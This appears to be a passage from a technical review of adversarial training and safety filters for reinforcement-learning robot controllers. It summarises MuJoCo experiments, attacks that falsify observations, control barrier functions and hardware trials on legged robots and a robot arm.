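
A performatively optimal policy gets the most reward when each policy is judged in the environment it creates. A performatively stable policy is the best policy for the environment it has created, assuming that environment stays fixed. The difference matters because engineers usually retrain a controller on recent data, and this process can converge only to a stable policy.

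Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions. If the policy chooses action $a$ with probability $\theta$, $a$ earns $0.5-\epsilon\theta$ and $b$ earns $0.5+\epsilon\theta$. Always choosing $b$ is stable and earns 0.5 per step. The average reward is $0.5+\epsilon\theta(1-2\theta)$, which is highest at $\theta=1/4$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, this optimal policy earns 0.525 per step. It is not stable, because $b$ earns more than $a$ under it. A controller retrained on that data would switch to $b$ entirely, and the average reward would return to 0.5.

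At the crossing, yielding is stable if drivers respond to it by going, and going is stable if they respond to it by yielding. The starting policy determines which one retraining reaches. If the first version is cautious, drivers learn to go, and the resulting data confirm that caution was right. Max-min training could start this process by producing a cautious first version. Only going is performatively optimal, and it is also the Stackelberg commitment.

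Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly enough and the objective includes a penalty that spreads the policy's visits over states and actions. For ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, the penalty's weight must exceed about 2 million, while the total discounted reward is at most 10 if each step earns at most 1. The penalty would dominate the objective, so the theorem is of little use for policies that anyone would want to deploy. They also test in a small grid world how convergence depends on the penalty and on the strength of the response.

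Drivers also need time to respond. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets the environment depend on its own previous state as well as on the current policy. Its retraining method combines data from several deployments, which is useful when the response depends strongly on what came before. Commuters who adjust over weeks would fit this model better than one in which the environment changes immediately.

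Responses with jumps remain a problem, because a small change of policy can then produce a completely different environment. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the smoothness assumption and lets the learner draw a policy at random from a mixture before each episode. The counterpart responds to whichever policy is drawn. Whether a stable mixture can be found depends on how we measure the gain from switching to another policy. Local stability weights each state by how often the deployed policies visit it, while global stability weights it by how often the alternative policy would.

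Mandal's algorithm approaches local stability however the environment responds, with a gap that shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. But a large improvement may still be possible at local stability. For example, a controller that always yields never enters the crossing, so how badly it would drive there doesn't affect the measure. Mandal constructs a case where local stability holds exactly, but every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

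Global stability requires a limit $\epsilon_P$ on how far the transition probabilities can move between any two policies. Even with this limit, the algorithm's guarantee leaves a gap of the order of $\lambda\epsilon_P/(1-\lambda)^3$, where $\lambda$ is the discount factor, and no algorithm that learns only from its own runs can guarantee a gap much below $\lambda\epsilon_P/(1-\lambda)$. Ignoring constants, these are 9 and 0.09 at $\lambda=0.9$ and $\epsilon_P=0.01$, when the total reward is at most 10. The theory does not yet settle whether the loss from an adaptive environment is negligible or nearly the whole reward.

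*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier work for finding only stable policies and aims for the optimal one. According to Mandal, methods of this kind need further conditions on the objective or on the form of the policy. They also require information about how the environment would respond to policies other than the current one. For example, a car that has always yielded has no data on how other drivers react when it goes first, and it can collect that data only by going first.

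## Simulation experiments on single machines

Most experiments on adversarial training leave other agents out. Researchers train a controller for one simulated robot, then change the forces on it, its mass or the friction of the ground, and record how far the score falls. These tests can show whether training against an adversary makes a controller more tolerant of errors in its model, and how much worse it then performs under ordinary conditions. They cannot show how a policy would do among drivers who adapt to it.

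### The first results with neural networks

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL, which alternates between improving a controller and improving an adversary, on five robots in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. For each robot, they trained 50 controllers with RARL and 50 with the same learning algorithm but no adversary, each from a different random start. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the best controller's score in each group when nothing disturbs the robot.

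| Body | Where the adversary pushes | No adversary | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum, a pole on a cart | Centre of the pole | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Torso and both feet | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer, three links in a thick fluid | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2 | 354 ± 2 |
| Hopper, a one-legged jumper | Foot | 3,614 ± 2 | 3,590 ± 7 |
| Walker2d, a two-legged walker | Both feet | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |

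RARL's best controller scored 7% higher on HalfCheetah and 8% higher on Walker2d, and about 1% lower on Swimmer and Hopper. RARL's average score over all runs was higher on all four, and its Hopper scores varied much less from run to run. The best Hopper controllers were almost equal, so RARL's higher average there probably came from fewer poor runs.

RARL's gain in undisturbed conditions is surprising because, in the linear theory, protection sacrifices some average performance. No controller can beat the best one for the nominal model in that model's own conditions, so where RARL scored higher, ordinary training had not found the best controller. The adversary may have helped by pushing the robot into states it would not otherwise have explored. A better learning algorithm might have closed the gap without an adversary, so these scores do not show that robustness can be gained without losing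 average performance.

Pinto and colleagues then changed the mass of the torso, or of the pole, without retraining the controllers. RARL's controllers performed better than those trained without an adversary. When the friction changed, the controllers trained without an adversary lost much of their score, and RARL's lost less. When mass and friction changed together on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL's controllers scored higher for most combinations. These tests excluded Swimmer because neither mass nor friction affects it much.

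RARL's adversary had only applied forces, but some of them act much like a change in friction. On Hopper, it learned to push against the robot's motion while the foot was in the air, and against gravity while the foot was on the ground, which reduced the foot's grip. On the pendulum, when the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up further to stay under the pole, and could run out of track. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have recovered by slowing down.

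In the last test, Pinto and colleagues froze each controller and trained a new adversary against it. RARL's controllers again did better, but they had an advantage because they had already trained against adversaries of the same type.

### Interfering with the controller's own actions

In RARL the designer has to choose where the adversary pushes. Action-robust training, which Tessler, Efroni and Mannor proposed in 2019, avoids this choice by letting the adversary interfere with the commands to the robot's own motors. Suppose the controller orders action $a$ and the adversary prefers $w$. The method has two versions, and in both a number $\alpha$ sets the adversary's influence:

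| Version | Action that the robot carries out |
|---|---|
| Noisy | $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha w$ |
| Probabilistic | $w$ with probability $\alpha$, otherwise $a$ |

Deshpande, Minai and Kumar, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control*, applied the probabilistic version to a simulated four-rotor drone. They point out that $\alpha$ defines an uncertainty set implicitly, so the designer does not have to write one down. A single critic $Q$ estimates the value of each action for both players. After a reward $r$ and a move to state $s'$, it learns towards the target

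$$r+\lambda\left[(1-\alpha)\,Q(s',\pi(s'))+\alpha\,Q(s',\bar\pi(s'))\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the controller's policy, $\bar\pi$ the adversary's and $\lambda$ the discount factor. The controller adjusts its policy to raise $Q$ and the adversary adjusts its own to lower it. The controller makes several updates for each one by the adversary, which is the reverse of the double-loop method that theory supports for linear systems. The robust policy nevertheless outperformed ordinary ones in simulations with physical parameters that were absent from training.

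Neither version lets the adversary push hard for long. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a motor whose commands run from −3 to 3, an adversary that opposes a full forward command in the noisy version reduces it from 3 to 2.4. In the probabilistic version, it can reverse the command completely, but the chance that it controls all of the next five steps is one in 100,000. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, consider the approach better suited to uncertain actions than to lasting disturbances.

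Lee and Lee tested action-robust training on a cart that had to balance a pole while a steady sideways force pushed on the pole. With no force, the average cost was 8.17 for the noisy version and 4.24 for the probabilistic version, compared with 0.61 for ordinary training. With the largest force, the costs were 34.7 and 43.3, compared with 28.8 for ordinary training. Action-robust training therefore worsened ordinary performance on this task without adding resistance to the force. Lee and Lee used only $\alpha=0.1$, and a smaller value might have done less harm to performance.

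### One adversary or several

The wind example suggested that a controller trained against one adversary might learn to counter only that adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues tested this on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot, by training controllers against either one adversary or several. The adversaries added a push to the controller's actions, up to a quarter as strong as the controller's largest action.

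Vinitsky and colleagues first paired controllers with adversaries from other training runs. Controllers trained against a single adversary scored well against that adversary but very badly against those from any other run, although all the adversaries had the same limits. Controllers trained against three adversaries generally kept their scores. The three might have been weaker opponents, so the researchers also tested the controllers with changed physics.

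The researchers chose the settings of each training method using a validation set of changes, which scaled the torso's mass and the friction of the whole body. A hold-out set of eight further tests gave high friction to some parts of the body and low friction to the rest. For comparison, the researchers trained controllers by domain randomization, drawing masses and frictions from the same ranges as the validation set. Each score in the table is an average over ten training runs.

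| Training | Hopper, validation | Hopper, hold-out | HalfCheetah, hold-out | Ant, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1,182 | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 1,094 | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 2,039 | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 2,021 | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomization | 2,662 | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

On Hopper, training against one adversary did slightly worse than training against none on the validation set, but nearly doubled the score on the hold-out set. A single adversary can therefore help, but not reliably. Three adversaries came close to domain randomization on the hold-out set, even though only domain randomization included changes in mass and friction during training. The differences on Ant are small, and the hold-out tests vary widely in difficulty, so the averages do not show whether those differences are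 real.

Domain randomization failed on HalfCheetah, where it scored 35% below training with no adversary. Friction ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 times the normal value, and the controller learned to do well at the low end and badly elsewhere. With a range from 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method. Maximizing average performance permits such trade-offs, but this can't fully explain the failure because domain randomization didn't maximize the average either. On HalfCheetah's validation set, which covers the conditions domain randomization trained on, it averaged 3,864, while the controllers trained against five adversaries averaged 6,323. Vinitsky and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of the optimization.

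Vinitsky and colleagues found that Hopper's hold-out score rose as they increased the number of adversaries to three, then tended to fall as they added more. They kept the total simulated experience fixed, so with eleven adversaries each one received about a tenth of it. They suspect that the controller learns to exploit adversaries that have had too little training, though they did not test this. They also leave open why several adversaries work better than one. The group may approximate a mixed equilibrium, or a larger group may be more likely to contain one strong adversary.

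Vinitsky and colleagues conjecture that a single adversary helped much more in Pinto and colleagues' experiments because it could apply forces to hand-picked parts of the body, which their own adversaries could not. The two groups also used different learning algorithms, which could also explain the difference. A later comparison by Dong and colleagues casts some doubt on both explanations. It used the same kind of forces and the same learning algorithm as Pinto and colleagues, yet on three bodies with no disturbance, controllers trained against one adversary scored about the same as controllers trained against none. Against newly trained adversaries, they did somewhat better on Hopper, but there was little difference on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

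### Concentrating on the worst few adversaries

To reduce conservatism, Dong and colleagues train the controller against the worst $k$ of its adversaries and update only those $k$ in each round.

A group of adversaries might also find the worst case more reliably than a single adversary. Suppose a randomly drawn adversary has a 5% chance of being nearly as harmful as the worst one possible. Dong and colleagues derive a formula under which 59 independent draws have a 95% probability of including at least one such adversary. But if the chance is one in a million, which may be more realistic for a neural network with thousands of parameters, reaching the same probability takes about three million draws. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the quantities in the formula are hard to estimate, and in practice they let the adversaries learn.

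The experimenters trained controllers with four methods, then froze each controller and trained new adversaries against it from ten random starts. The table shows normalized scores, where higher is better. The population method averages over all its adversaries, as Vinitsky and colleagues do.

| Body and test | No adversary | One adversary | Population | Worst $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, undisturbed | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
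| Hopper, new adversary | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah, undisturbed | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah, new adversary | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d, undisturbed | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Walker2d, new adversary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The worst-$k$ method had the highest score against new adversaries on every body, and lost almost nothing in undisturbed conditions. The population method did well on Hopper but lost half the undisturbed score on Walker2d, a body that Vinitsky and colleagues had not tested. The exact ranking on undisturbed Walker2d is uncertain because the worst-$k$ score there has a standard deviation of 0.44, more than half its average.

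Robustness also depended on which adversaries were updated. When Dong and colleagues updated every adversary in each round on Hopper, the controller became much less robust. It did poorly even against the adversaries in its training group, which suggests that the training had failed.

### Limiting the size of the disturbance

Other researchers keep a single adversary and restrain it. Lee and Lee cite a 2022 method by Zhai and colleagues that adds a dissipation constraint to RARL. Such a constraint treats the state as holding a store of energy, and limits how fast a disturbance can add to it:

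$$\text{cost}_t+V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)\le\gamma^2\|w_t\|^2$$

Here $V$ measures the stored energy. In a linear H-infinity game, $V(x)=x^\top Px$ satisfies this inequality, where $P$ is the Riccati solution. The same guarantee holds for a neural controller only if the inequality is also satisfied in states the robot never visits in training. Lee and Lee object that such methods need extra tuning and computation.

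They propose a method without a separate constraint, called cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training, or CoDRA. The adversary tries to maximize

$$\frac{J_1}{J_2}=\frac{\text{total discounted cost}}{\text{total discounted squared disturbance}}$$

In practice, both players optimize the logarithm of this ratio. The adversary strengthens its push only if the cost rises by a larger percentage than the squared push does. Suppose it pushes 10% harder, which raises the squared push by 21%. If the cost rises by 15%, the ratio falls and the adversary weakens its push again, but if the extra force topples the pole and the cost rises by 50%, the adversary keeps the stronger push. The controller's updates point in the same direction as in RARL and differ only in size, so the ratio affects the controller only through the disturbances it meets in training.

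In a linear system that starts at rest, doubling every push quadruples both totals, so the ratio depends on the timing and direction of the pushes but not their size. When a pole can fall, the best attack is probably close to the weakest push that still topples it. In these experiments the pole starts slightly off balance, so $J_1$ is positive even without any disturbance, and the ratio $J_1/J_2$ grows without limit as the push shrinks to zero. The implementation avoids this problem by adding 1 to each of the two scaling factors in the update, which is roughly like maximizing $(J_1+1)/(J_2+1)$.

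The resemblance to H-infinity control is loose, because CoDRA measures the ratio only for the one adversary it has trained. Lee and Lee state that the method gives no formal H-infinity guarantee and leave one to future work.

The experiments compared CoDRA with six alternatives on two balancing tasks, with 20 training runs each. In the single-pendulum task, the run continues even if the pole falls. The table gives average costs, where lower is better. The last column shows the worst result over a range of pole and cart masses, with no force applied.

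| Training method, single pendulum | No force | Largest force | Worst masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| Domain randomization of masses | 0.78 | 53.6 | 11.8 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.5 | 21.9 |
| Action-robust, probabilistic | 4.24 | 43.3 | 20.3 |
| Action-robust, noisy | 8.17 | 34.7 | 28.7 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.1 | 16.7 |

Domain randomization did best on the changes it was trained for and worst under the largest force. CoDRA was not the best in any column. Its costs varied so much between training runs that Lee and Lee found no significant difference between it and the best alternative under the largest force.

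CoDRA did much better on a double pendulum, a harder task in which a fall ends the run and adds a large penalty. With no force, its average cost was 0.08, about a thirtieth of the cost with ordinary training. Under a force of 4, it fell in 8% of runs, while the other methods in Lee and Lee's main comparison fell in 54 to 100%. Under a force of 6, above the adversary's limit of 5 in training, CoDRA fell in 78% of runs and its lead over RARL was barely significant. CoDRA had the lowest cost for eight of nine combinations of link masses. In the ninth, which paired a light lower link with a heavy upper one, its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for probabilistic action-robust training.

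Random pushes gave part of this benefit without a learned adversary. At a force of 2, controllers trained with random forces had an average cost of 2.54, compared with 0.62 for CoDRA's controllers. Averaged over the combinations of masses, the difference between the two methods was not significant. The very low cost with no force also suggests that the other methods had not learned the task well in their 100,000 training steps. As with RARL on HalfCheetah, some of the apparent robustness may just be better learning.

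### Signs of the predicted instabilities

In theory, alternating training can stop at a poor solution, favour whatever counters the current adversary, or make a controller unstable. When Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries, their results gave good evidence of the first two problems, and they concluded that single-adversary training had probably found a poor local optimum.

The evidence for outright instability is less direct. Lee and Lee blame an unrestrained adversary for the weak results of earlier methods. In their experiment, RARL had the lowest cost on the undisturbed single pendulum but a much higher cost than CoDRA on the undisturbed double pendulum. This result fits the linear theory, in which training fails when the adversary can destabilize the current controller. But training with no adversary also did badly on the double pendulum, so the adversary cannot be the only cause.

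The cap on the adversary's force may also hide the effect in these experiments. Researchers cannot tell from a final score whether a controller fell into a cycle, settled early on a poor policy or became unstable during training. For a pendulum close to upright, they could compare the trained controller and adversary with the exact linear solution, as Morimoto and Doya did with a simpler learner.

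### Testing with fresh attackers

A controller may score well against its training adversary only because the adversary is weak, and a low score may reflect a poor controller rather than a strong adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore chose their training settings by how well the controllers performed under changed physics. Training a new adversary against the frozen controller is a more demanding test, but whether that adversary succeeds depends on settings such as its learning rate.

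*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) studies how much these settings matter. Its attackers falsify the controller's observations but do not change the robot's physics, so the scores do not measure robustness to other machines. The lesson about testing probably applies to other machines too, because in both cases an attacker has to learn how to exploit a particular controller.

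Researchers trained controllers with six defences and attacked each one with 432 versions of one attack that differed only in their settings. For each defence, they selected the strongest 5%, or about 22 versions. These selections overlapped little between defences. A researcher who tunes an attack against one controller and then reuses it on a second may therefore conclude that the second is robust when the attack merely has the wrong settings for it.

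A defence's measured worst score also depends on the type of attack used to test it. Andam and colleagues used three types: one learns the value of actions, one learns to output false observations directly, and one first picks a harmful action and then looks for an observation that will cause it. On Walker2d, one defence scored 4,701 against the strongest attacker that output false observations directly, but only 1,624 against the strongest that learned action values. Testing only with attackers that output false observations directly would have overstated the defence's worst score almost threefold.

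Altogether they trained 2,328 attackers per controller, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200. The next table gives each controller's score without an attack and against the strongest attacker.

| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg: penalty when false observations change the action | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial: training on a bound for the worst-case loss | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
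| SA-ATLA: alternating training with a learned attacker | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA: the same with a more efficient attacker | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL: extra network for worst-case value | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

SA-ATLA, the method most like RARL, lost over 90% of its score on HalfCheetah and Walker2d when tested against enough new attackers. On both simulated robots, the defence with the highest score in normal conditions had the lowest score under attack.

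Advis, the researchers' own method, had the best worst-case score on all three bodies. It calculates how much false observations could change the controller's action probabilities, then reweights recorded runs as if the worst change had happened. If a good action's probability could fall from 0.8 to 0.6, each step with that action multiplies the run's weight by 0.75, so ten such steps reduce the weight from 1 to about 0.06. Because long runs end up with extreme weights, Advis uses short stretches of each run.

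In these experiments, protection against strong attacks came with lower scores in normal conditions. On Hopper, Advis scored 27% less than SA-Reg without an attack and 39% more against the strongest attacker. On Walker2d, it scored 28% less than the best defence in normal conditions. Andam and colleagues also compared average scores over the most harmful attackers. On Walker2d, Advis scored higher than SA-Reg when the average covered the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, and lower when it covered more. An average or median over all attackers can be misleading, because in one of their comparisons a controller that a few attackers could defeat completely did better on both measures than one that none could.

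The test used the same attackers to choose each defence's final settings and to score it, so the worst-case scores are probably somewhat optimistic. Each defence had only three training runs. The attacks on the six defences took about 8,300 hours of processor time per body, more than most groups will want to use. Trying up to 56 random settings for one attack took less processor time, but it never found a stronger attacker than the full search did.

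Using many attackers does not guarantee variety either. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue that defences against independent errors at each step can collapse when an attacker links its errors over time. Their attacker can change its false observation only gradually at first, but the permitted change grows with the size of its previous errors. They report that their defence, which estimates the worst-case safety cost, lowers that cost by a factor of 191 in the most favourable case they found.

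By these standards, the tests in the force-based experiments are limited. Dong and colleagues trained new adversaries from ten random starts for each controller, and Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries among existing runs. Lee and Lee replaced the adversary with constant forces, which they acknowledge is not a worst-case test. A more thorough search for attackers might lower any of the scores, including the highest.

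## Trials on physical robots

Finding a controller's worst case can take thousands of falls, which would wreck a real robot. Researchers therefore train the controller against an adversary in simulation and then copy it to the robot. In the physical trials, people, heavy objects and slippery surfaces usually replace the adversary, because it is hard to apply a computed force to a moving body at exactly the right moment. Most of these trials use four-legged robots.

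### Pushes, kicks and grease

Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, trained a walking controller against a second network that pushed the simulated robot with up to 100 newtons. They added a version of the dissipation constraint that limits how much a push can reduce performance, in proportion to the push's force rather than the square of its force. Training enforces the constraint only on average over recorded steps, so a controller can satisfy it overall while violating it in a few dangerous states.

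Long and colleagues ran the controller on Unitree's four-legged Aliengo robot. It climbed stairs and crossed slopes and slippery ground while people kicked it and pulled on its trunk and legs. A second controller, trained to walk on the hind legs alone, kept a Unitree A1 upright through pushes and collisions. In the project's videos, a standing robot withstands hits from balls of 3 and 5 kilograms, and an adult drags a walking robot by the leg on a staircase.

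Long and colleagues gave no counts of trials or falls on hardware. On a floor covered with grease, they compared their controller with the robot's built-in one, which plans its movements from a model. These two controllers differ in much more than the adversary. They made a fairer comparison, with the same learning method trained on random pushes, only in simulation. There, both learned controllers did about equally well on slopes under random pushes, but the one trained without an adversary failed at the first attack by a newly trained opponent.

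### A computed attack on a real robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a learned attack on a real four-legged robot, ANYmal. They targeted a controller that had worked in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robot competition, and rarely failed in the field. The attacker could falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3 degrees, alter its speed commands by up to half a metre per second, and push on its feet with up to 15 newtons. In simulation, any two of these together could make the robot fall, but no single one could.

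The researchers left out the pushes on the real robot because they could not reproduce them accurately. Software can insert false orientations and commands exactly, and these made the ANYmal lose its balance on flat ground, as they had in simulation. With orientation errors of at most 2 degrees, the attack failed both in simulation and on the robot. The robot's own orientation estimates were sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor, so the attack's errors were realistic in size, though their order was unusually harmful.

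Shi and colleagues then continued the controller's training in simulation, replacing the usual random disturbances with the attacker's 5% of the time. A newly trained attacker could not topple the retrained controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also withstood this attack while its operator added further disturbances. On a wet whiteboard, where the original controller quickly lost its balance, the retrained one recovered better. Ordinary performance hardly changed. On four kinds of terrain, the average error in following speed commands changed by at most 0.008 metres per second. Shi and colleagues warn that more frequent attacks during training could make the controller too cautious.

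The attacker's goal also mattered. In one simulated test, an attacker that minimized the controller's reward, as in RARL, made the robot walk badly but did not make it fall. Shi and colleagues therefore rewarded their attacker for making the robot fall. A designer who mainly cares about falls may learn little from an attacker trained only to lower the controller's reward.

Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple a simulated robot that ran a simpler controller, using joysticks. Only three succeeded, and the fastest needed 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 for a learned attacker under similar restrictions. If people are no better at this with their hands than with joysticks, a learned attacker may still easily topple a robot that stays up when a person pushes it.

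### How a safety filter uses the worst case

The controllers above prepare for the adversary in everything they do, whereas a safety filter leaves an ordinary task policy in control until a fallback policy, trained against an adversary, has to take over. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, start from a safety margin $g(x)$, which is negative when the robot has failed. For a walking robot, it could be the height of the body above the ground minus 10 centimetres. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin that the best possible controller can guarantee from then on:

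$$V(x)=\min\left\{g(x),\;\max_u\min_{d\in D}V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\right\}$$

Here $f$ gives the next state and $D$ is the set of permitted disturbances. The simplest filter carries out the task policy's action if the next state has $V\ge0$ under every disturbance in $D$. Otherwise it uses the fallback's action.

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 10 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second squared, and the designer assumes that a disturbance can reduce this by at most 1 metre per second squared. In the worst case, the car then needs 12.5 metres to stop. The filter does not override the task policy until the car is about that far from the obstacle, so it does not slow the car on an open road, whereas a max-min policy might drive slowly all the way.

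The filter still depends on the bound. If a wet road reduces the car's deceleration by 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 16.7 metres to stop. The filter starts braking 12.5 metres from the obstacle, so the car hits it at 5 metres per second. Designing for the wet road from the start would make the car brake about 4 metres earlier on every approach, including on dry roads.

Counterparts that learn can stay within the bound and still make the filter intervene more often, for example if drivers discover that the car always brakes when they cut in. If the bound allows any neighbour to swerve at any moment, almost every position in dense traffic counts as close to danger, so the fallback would be in control most of the time.

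### Errors in a learned filter

Researchers cannot calculate $V$ exactly for a robot with many joints, so they train a neural network to estimate it. Oh and colleagues tested the effects of relying on such an estimate on a simulated Go2, another four-legged Unitree robot, while a learned adversary pushed its torso with up to 50 newtons. Without a filter, the robot stayed safe in 16% of 50 trials. The simple switching filter raised this only to 38%. It waits until the last moment to intervene, when a small error in the estimate can cause a failure. It also switched so rapidly between the two policies that the robot made little progress.

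Their own filter intervenes earlier and more gently. It limits how much the safety value can fall in one step in the worst case, and chooses the action closest to the task policy's within that limit. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials against one trained adversary, though its true failure rate against that adversary could still be as high as 6%.

Calculating the worst disturbance for each possible action would take too long while the robot is moving, so a second network supplies it. The proof therefore covers only disturbance policies close to the one this network has learned. Oh and colleagues suggest checking the filter afterwards, either by statistical calibration or by testing the fallback against the adversary in a fast simulator while the robot is running.

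### Filters on real legged robots

Wang and colleagues, whose MAGICS method has a local convergence proof, used it to train a filter for a real Go2 robot. A person tugged on the robot with a peak force above 120 newtons, about the weight of 12 kilograms, and it stayed up for the whole 25-second test. They concluded that their filter was more robust than one trained with ISAACS, an earlier adversarial method that updates the networks in turn. A person can pull harder when the robot stumbles, so this test is more demanding than a fixed push. But people do not pull the same way twice, so the comparison gives little information about how large the difference is.

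*Winning a Won Game* (2026) adds a requirement for tasks in which reaching the goal can itself be dangerous. For example, a robot that jumps across a gap may fall over on the far side, so the filter has to preserve the possibility of crossing, landing safely and staying safe afterwards. A real Go2 did all three with a simple walking policy that only steered towards the far side. An adversary pushed the robot with up to 30 newtons, but only in simulation.

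Because the filter is separate from the task policy, one filter can in principle work with many policies. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) tests this on a four-legged Unitree Go1 with several route planners and walking policies, both in simulation and on the real robot.

### An arm that serves eggs

The most detailed hardware numbers come from Seo and Bajcsy. Their robot arm, a Franka Research 3, had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without dropping it or turning it over. The experimenters varied the friction by leaving the spatula bare or covering it with one of two kinds of tape. They replayed 50 recorded movement sequences on each of the three surfaces, for a total of 150 runs. The drop in the failure rate from 44% to 13% therefore means about 20 failures instead of 66. A filter that relied on average predictions worked on only some of the surfaces. Thirty of the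 50 recordings had originally ended in failure, so the rates do not measure how often the arm would fail in normal use.

In a second experiment, a learned policy proposed eight possible sequences of movements at a time, and the robot carried out the one with the best predicted worst case. The success rate rose from 35% (7 of 20 runs) to 70% (14 of 20). If both methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time.

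In a related simulation, the arm tilts one block so that another slides off it onto a third. The results show when a filter preserves ordinary performance. The table gives percentages of runs. "Unrestricted" means that the adversary could also choose predictions unlike anything in the training data.

| Task policy | Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recording | None | 33 | 47 | 20 |
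| Replayed recording | Calibrated | 34 | 11 | 55 |
| Replayed recording | Unrestricted | 5 | 6 | 89 |
| Learned policy | None | 44 | 54 | 2 |
| Learned policy | Calibrated | 73 | 19 | 8 |
| Learned policy | Unrestricted | 0 | 43 | 57 |

With replayed recordings, the calibrated filter prevented about three quarters of the failures but barely increased the number of successful runs, probably because a fixed recording cannot adjust after an interruption. The learned policy could continue from wherever the fallback left the blocks, and the filter raised its success rate by 29 percentage points. Filtering therefore interferes less with completing the task when the task policy can recover from interventions. With the unrestricted adversary, the filter was so pessimistic that the learned policy never finished the task.

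### A human opponent

In most of these trials, the disturbance had no aim of its own, but *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had a Go2 robot play a touchdown game against a person. The attacker tries to reach the far end of the field before time runs out, and the defender tries to stop it. The robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or starts a collision.

Training had two stages. The first trained a safety filter, which defined what counted as safe, by playing the robot against a worst-case opponent that tried only to make it fail. In the second, the task policy learned its tactics with the filter switched on, playing to win against current and earlier versions of simulated players that tried to score.

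The physical robot feinted past the person to score and, when defending, followed quick changes of direction. Robots trained with other safe-learning methods left the field while turning, ran into the person or fell while chasing. Wu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not make a player easier to exploit if both players make only safe moves. However, a learned filter is not perfect, and a human opponent may make unsafe moves.

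The person could adapt to the robot, unlike a ball or a patch of grease. But a touchdown for one side is a loss for the other, so adversarial training suits this game better than it suits driving, where both sides want to avoid a crash.

### Small trials and routine use

Twenty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure for each kind of disturbance. More runs would not make the disturbances harsher, and only Shi and colleagues applied a computed attack to the hardware. Their attack used false readings and commands, so it did not test how the robot would cope with the worst push or the most troublesome neighbour.

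The researchers who developed the methods ran all of these trials as demonstrations or experiments. The ANYmal controller's use in the underground competition came closest to routine operation, but that was the original version, trained with random disturbances. The version retrained against an attacker has only the later tests on rough slopes, sand and mountain paths. Short trials, such as the week in Nashville, also give people little time to adapt to the machine.

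## Experiments among other adaptive agents

In simulation, unlike in a short physical trial, a counterpart can adapt its behaviour over millions of steps of practice against the same controller. Many such tests use games in which one side's win is the other's loss. Researchers have also tested cooperation and driving, where counterparts have their own aims, but most counterparts in those tests were not learning.

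### A blocker that wins by lying down

Self-play trains a policy against current or earlier versions of itself, or of an opponent that learns alongside it. In a competitive game this is a kind of adversarial training, so its policies ought to be robust. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Policies*, using simulated robots that other researchers had trained to wrestle, take penalty kicks and run past a blocker. Each robot had trained for between 680 and 1,360 million steps. Gleave and colleagues froze one player, the victim, and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. The opponent could only move its own body, and could not alter the victim's sensors or inspect its network.

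In the running game, one humanoid robot tries to reach a finish line and another tries to stop it. The blocker from self-play won 47% of games. The new blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

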